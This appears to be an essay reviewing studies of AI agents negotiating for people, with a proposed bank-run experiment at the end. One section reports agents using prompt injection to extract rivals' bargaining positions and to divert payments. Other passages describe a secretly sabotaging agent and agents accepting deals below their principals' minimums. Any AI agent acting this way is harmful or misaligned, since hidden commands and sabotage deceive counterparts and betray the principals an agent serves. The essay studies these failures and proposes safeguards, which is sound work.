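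All the models favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. This does no harm if the later offers are no better, but it rewards businesses for answering quickly rather than for offering a good price. The same bias might help depositors' agents reach a standstill agreement sooner, because they would sign the first reasonable text, but it would also let the fastest agent write the exit clause.

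These markets have little in common with a crisis. If an agent fails to sell a bicycle, its owner still has the bicycle and nobody else is harmed. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) points out that the results also depend on the model and the set-up, which makes studies hard to compare.

### Contracts between selfish agents

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when they can earn more by acting selfishly. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, made more than 50,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, with instructions to earn as many points as possible. In the unmodified games, the newer models almost always chose selfishly. Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. In the table, 0% is what players earn if everyone is selfish and 100% is what they earn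 if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Changing partners, who can see a player's past choices | 23% to 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that acts for all players who delegate to it | 70% |
| A contract with payments that depend on each player's choice | 80% |

The agents proposed the contracts themselves and voted on which to use, so the result supports the idea that AI agents can escape a bad outcome by bargaining. But the game enforced every contract automatically, and nothing got worse while the agents deliberated.

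The friction argument fits assurance games best, and Tewolde and colleagues included one, the stag hunt, as a check. Hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a hare alone. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag, although nobody gains by abandoning a partner who chooses it. This is a reason to worry about bank runs, because it suggests that even a fairly recent model may take the safe option when everyone would do better if nobody took it.

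Contracts were the only arrangement that failed to solve the stag hunt for GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts are too complicated for weaker models. If so, depositors with cheap, weaker agents might do better with a trusted mediator than with an elaborate contract.

### A running clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) gave pairs of GPT-5.1 agents four, five or six minutes to settle the terms of a job. The simulation calculated elapsed time as if the agents were speaking at 150 words a minute. Agents that were told the time limit only at the start reached agreement in 12 of 300 negotiations, or 4%. Agents that were told the time remaining with each message reached agreement in 32%.

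The agents had enough time to reach a deal. Four minutes allowed 600 words, or about six messages of their usual length, and the same model reached a deal in 99% of negotiations when the limit was five messages instead. Agents that couldn't see a countdown kept bargaining as if the deadline were far away. Offers were about equally good with and without the countdown, but agents that could see it were far more willing to accept them.

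An agent like this would be a poor choice to arrange a standstill in the last minutes before a bank runs out of cash. Showing it the time helped, but two thirds of the negotiations still failed. The effect varied between models, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, so newer agents may track time better. A safer design would give agents a fixed number of messages and ensure they can exchange them all before the real deadline.

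### A saboteur at the table

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five agents that had to settle five issues, such as a project's budget and location. A deal needed four votes, and one agent secretly wanted the talks to fail. Every game contained a deal that met the minimum demands of all four honest agents, so they could have passed it without the saboteur.

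Even so, in the main version, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents agreed in only 47% of 200 games and Grok 4.1 Fast agents in 41.5%. Sabotage did not always prevent agreement, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents agreed in 94.5% of games.

When the agents scored one another after each game, they correctly rated the saboteur lowest in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. But the scores alone did not significantly raise the rate of agreement. Instructions on how to use them did, at least for Grok, whose rate rose from 45.5% to 68.5% in a version with more flexible negotiators. Gemini's rate rose less.

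The agents' private reasoning helps explain the failures. Some agents held out for better terms because many rounds remained. Others voted against an acceptable deal because they expected it to fail anyway. In one game, an agent voted no because it assumed two others would too, but one of them voted yes, and there was no deal. A bank depositor who withdraws because she expects others to withdraw makes the same kind of mistake.

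A signed agreement may also achieve less than it promises. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulated six countries bargaining over tariffs and trade while shortages and export bans disrupted their plans. After the countries signed a deal, the simulation calculated how many goods they could deliver. An ordinary prompted model reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1 out of 100 on an index of economic health, while an agent that learned from the results of earlier deals scored 68.8. A standstill could fail similarly if the depositors' agents sign it but the bank still runs out of cash.

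### Mediators for angry people

AI can also mediate disputes. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played the seller in a bitter quarrel over a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o as the buyer. The disputes had either no mediator, an untrained human mediator or a mediator built on GPT-5. The AI mediators were significantly better than the human ones at reducing negative emotion, and they suggested more trade-offs. There was only marginal evidence that they also helped both sides get more of what they wanted.

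*From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) reports that language models reduced hostility in online arguments, but the people arguing were simulated too.

A mediator that calms people could restore some hesitation in a crisis where leaders still make the decisions. It would do less for two AI agents, which don't get angry. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the mediators also knew what each side cared about most, which hostile governments would be reluctant to reveal. Neither study involved armed groups or states. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) places language models in games drawn from theories of war, but as a tool for international relations research rather than a test of peacemaking.

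### When one side has the better agent

If bargaining between agents replaced human friction, people with weaker agents might get worse deals. Anthropic tested this by running extra copies of its staff market, in which each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

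People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice, and rated their deals just as fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one market and Opus in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If people were equally likely to prefer either, a split at least this favourable to Opus would occur about 17% of the time.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar gap with larger purchases. They had nine models, now old, bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses in every pairing, for about 20,000 negotiations in total. In the 39 cases where every pairing reached a deal, weaker buyers paid up to 2% more, and weaker sellers earned 7% to 14% less, than DeepSeek-R1 did when bargaining with a copy of itself.

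Better models do not close the gap between the two sides unless both have them, but market rules might. Under contracts in *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%. Any score above 100% comes out of another player's earnings. Under a mediator, with no payments between players, the two models scored 85% and 86%. Claude's score under contracts varied a lot from game to game, so the true difference could be smaller. It still makes sense that a strong agent has less to win when an agreement sets the same terms for everyone, such as a 48-hour wait.

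### Agents that the other side can manipulate

The entry that claimed the most value in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition made other agents reveal their bargaining positions by hiding commands in its messages, a technique called prompt injection. Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers' agents told the seller their budget when simply asked, and some of these agents then paid more than the listed retail price.

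Bansal and colleagues let businesses lie in their descriptions. Some invented awards or customer reviews, some spread scare stories about competitors, and some used prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. The scare stories are the most relevant to a crisis, because a false report that a rival restaurant is poisoning its customers works much like a false report that a bank is failing.

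Newer models resist manipulation better, but some are also better at deceiving. In Sarker and colleagues' games, honest agents identified a Gemini saboteur in 97% to 99% of assessments and a Grok saboteur in 89% to 96%.

Rules can make manipulation less profitable. Vaccaro and colleagues also scored agents on the other side's satisfaction, and the prompt-injecting entry came in the bottom 4% on that measure, which ruined its overall ranking. The best all-round entry included safeguards to keep other agents from reading its plans. In a bank run, a satisfaction score would come too late, but limiting messages to a standard form with no free text would leave less room to hide commands.

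### Agreements that a principal would regret

One participant in Anthropic's market had an agent that bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Regret would matter more in a crisis, because a principal who thinks his agent gave away too much has a reason to break the agreement.

A high rate of agreement can mislead. Sarker and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini agents without step-by-step reasoning agreed in 99.5% of games, but in 68% of those agreements at least one agent accepted less than its own stated minimum.

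| Model | Games with an agreement | Agreements below someone's minimum | Games with a sound agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 68% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 15% | 81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 46% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% | 41.5% |

Reasoning helped both models, although Grok's agents reached fewer agreements once they stopped accepting bad ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) similarly reports that more capable models in supply-chain bargaining signed fewer contracts that left their own side worse off. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the small Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget 12% of the time, compared with 3% or less for the newer OpenAI and DeepSeek models.

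An ordinary program could block any deal that breaks a stated limit. It could not have blocked the snowboard purchase, because nobody had thought to tell the agent not to buy a snowboard. A cooling-off period would let people cancel such purchases, but it wouldn't suit a standstill agreement among depositors, which would be of little use in a panic if they could cancel it when frightened.

### The same bank run, four ways

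None of these studies compares how bargaining agents and the slower people they would replace behave in a crisis where waiting can save everyone. An experiment could make this comparison using a simulated bank.

Ten people each start the week with $50 in a bank. If the bank survives the week, everyone who stayed gets $55. The first three people to withdraw get their $50 back, but the third withdrawal makes the bank fail, and everyone still in it gets $20. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for anyone who thinks the bank has more than an 86% chance of surviving.

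At some point, everyone receives a rumour that the bank's loans have gone bad. In half of the groups the rumour is false, and a correction arrives after a random time that averages six hours. In the other half the rumour is true, the bank is certain to fail, and the $20 shrinks every hour the bank stays open. Some rumours are true because otherwise an agent that never withdrew would look perfect.

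The researchers would assign each group at random to one version of the game.

| Version | Who decides | Extra rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slow people | The participants, on their phones | None |
| Fast agents | AI agents with participants' written instructions | None |
| Fast agents that can bargain | The same kind of agents | Agents can sign agreements, which the bank's software enforces |
| Fast agents with a delay | The same kind of agents | No withdrawal takes effect until ten hours after the rumour |

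People should play while going about their normal lives, since volunteers watching a laboratory screen don't respond slowly. The ten-hour delay would give a correction an 81% chance of arriving in time. In the bargaining version, the number of depositors who cannot join an agreement should vary from none to three, because three such depositors could make the bank fail by themselves.

The main outcomes to compare are how often banks fail after a false rumour and how much depositors lose after a true one. In the bargaining version, researchers should also record how long agreements take, whether anyone tricks an agent into signing, and whether people given weaker agents end up with less. Afterwards, participants should read what their agents signed and say whether they would have signed it themselves.

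If banks fail no more often with fast agents than with people, the friction argument is wrong about this game. If they fail more often, but bargaining brings failures back to the human level without increasing losses from true rumours, then bargaining has replaced the friction. A delay would be a simpler solution if it worked equally well.

The experiment would be expensive. Suppose banks fail after 20% of false rumours when people make the decisions and 40% when fast agents do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 80 groups with a false rumour in each version. Adding the same number with a true rumour brings the total to 6,400 people. Payouts could reach about $250,000. Smaller deposits would cost less, but people might not take them seriously.

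People and AI agents also differ in judgement, so a gap between the first two versions would not prove that speed caused it. A follow-up could make each agent wait as long as one of the people in the first version took. If banks then survived as often as they did with people, the difference in speed would probably explain the gap.

The same four versions would also work for a game in which two nuclear powers receive a missile warning that may be false. The researchers should enforce agreements in only half of those games, because nobody could enforce them between real nuclear powers.
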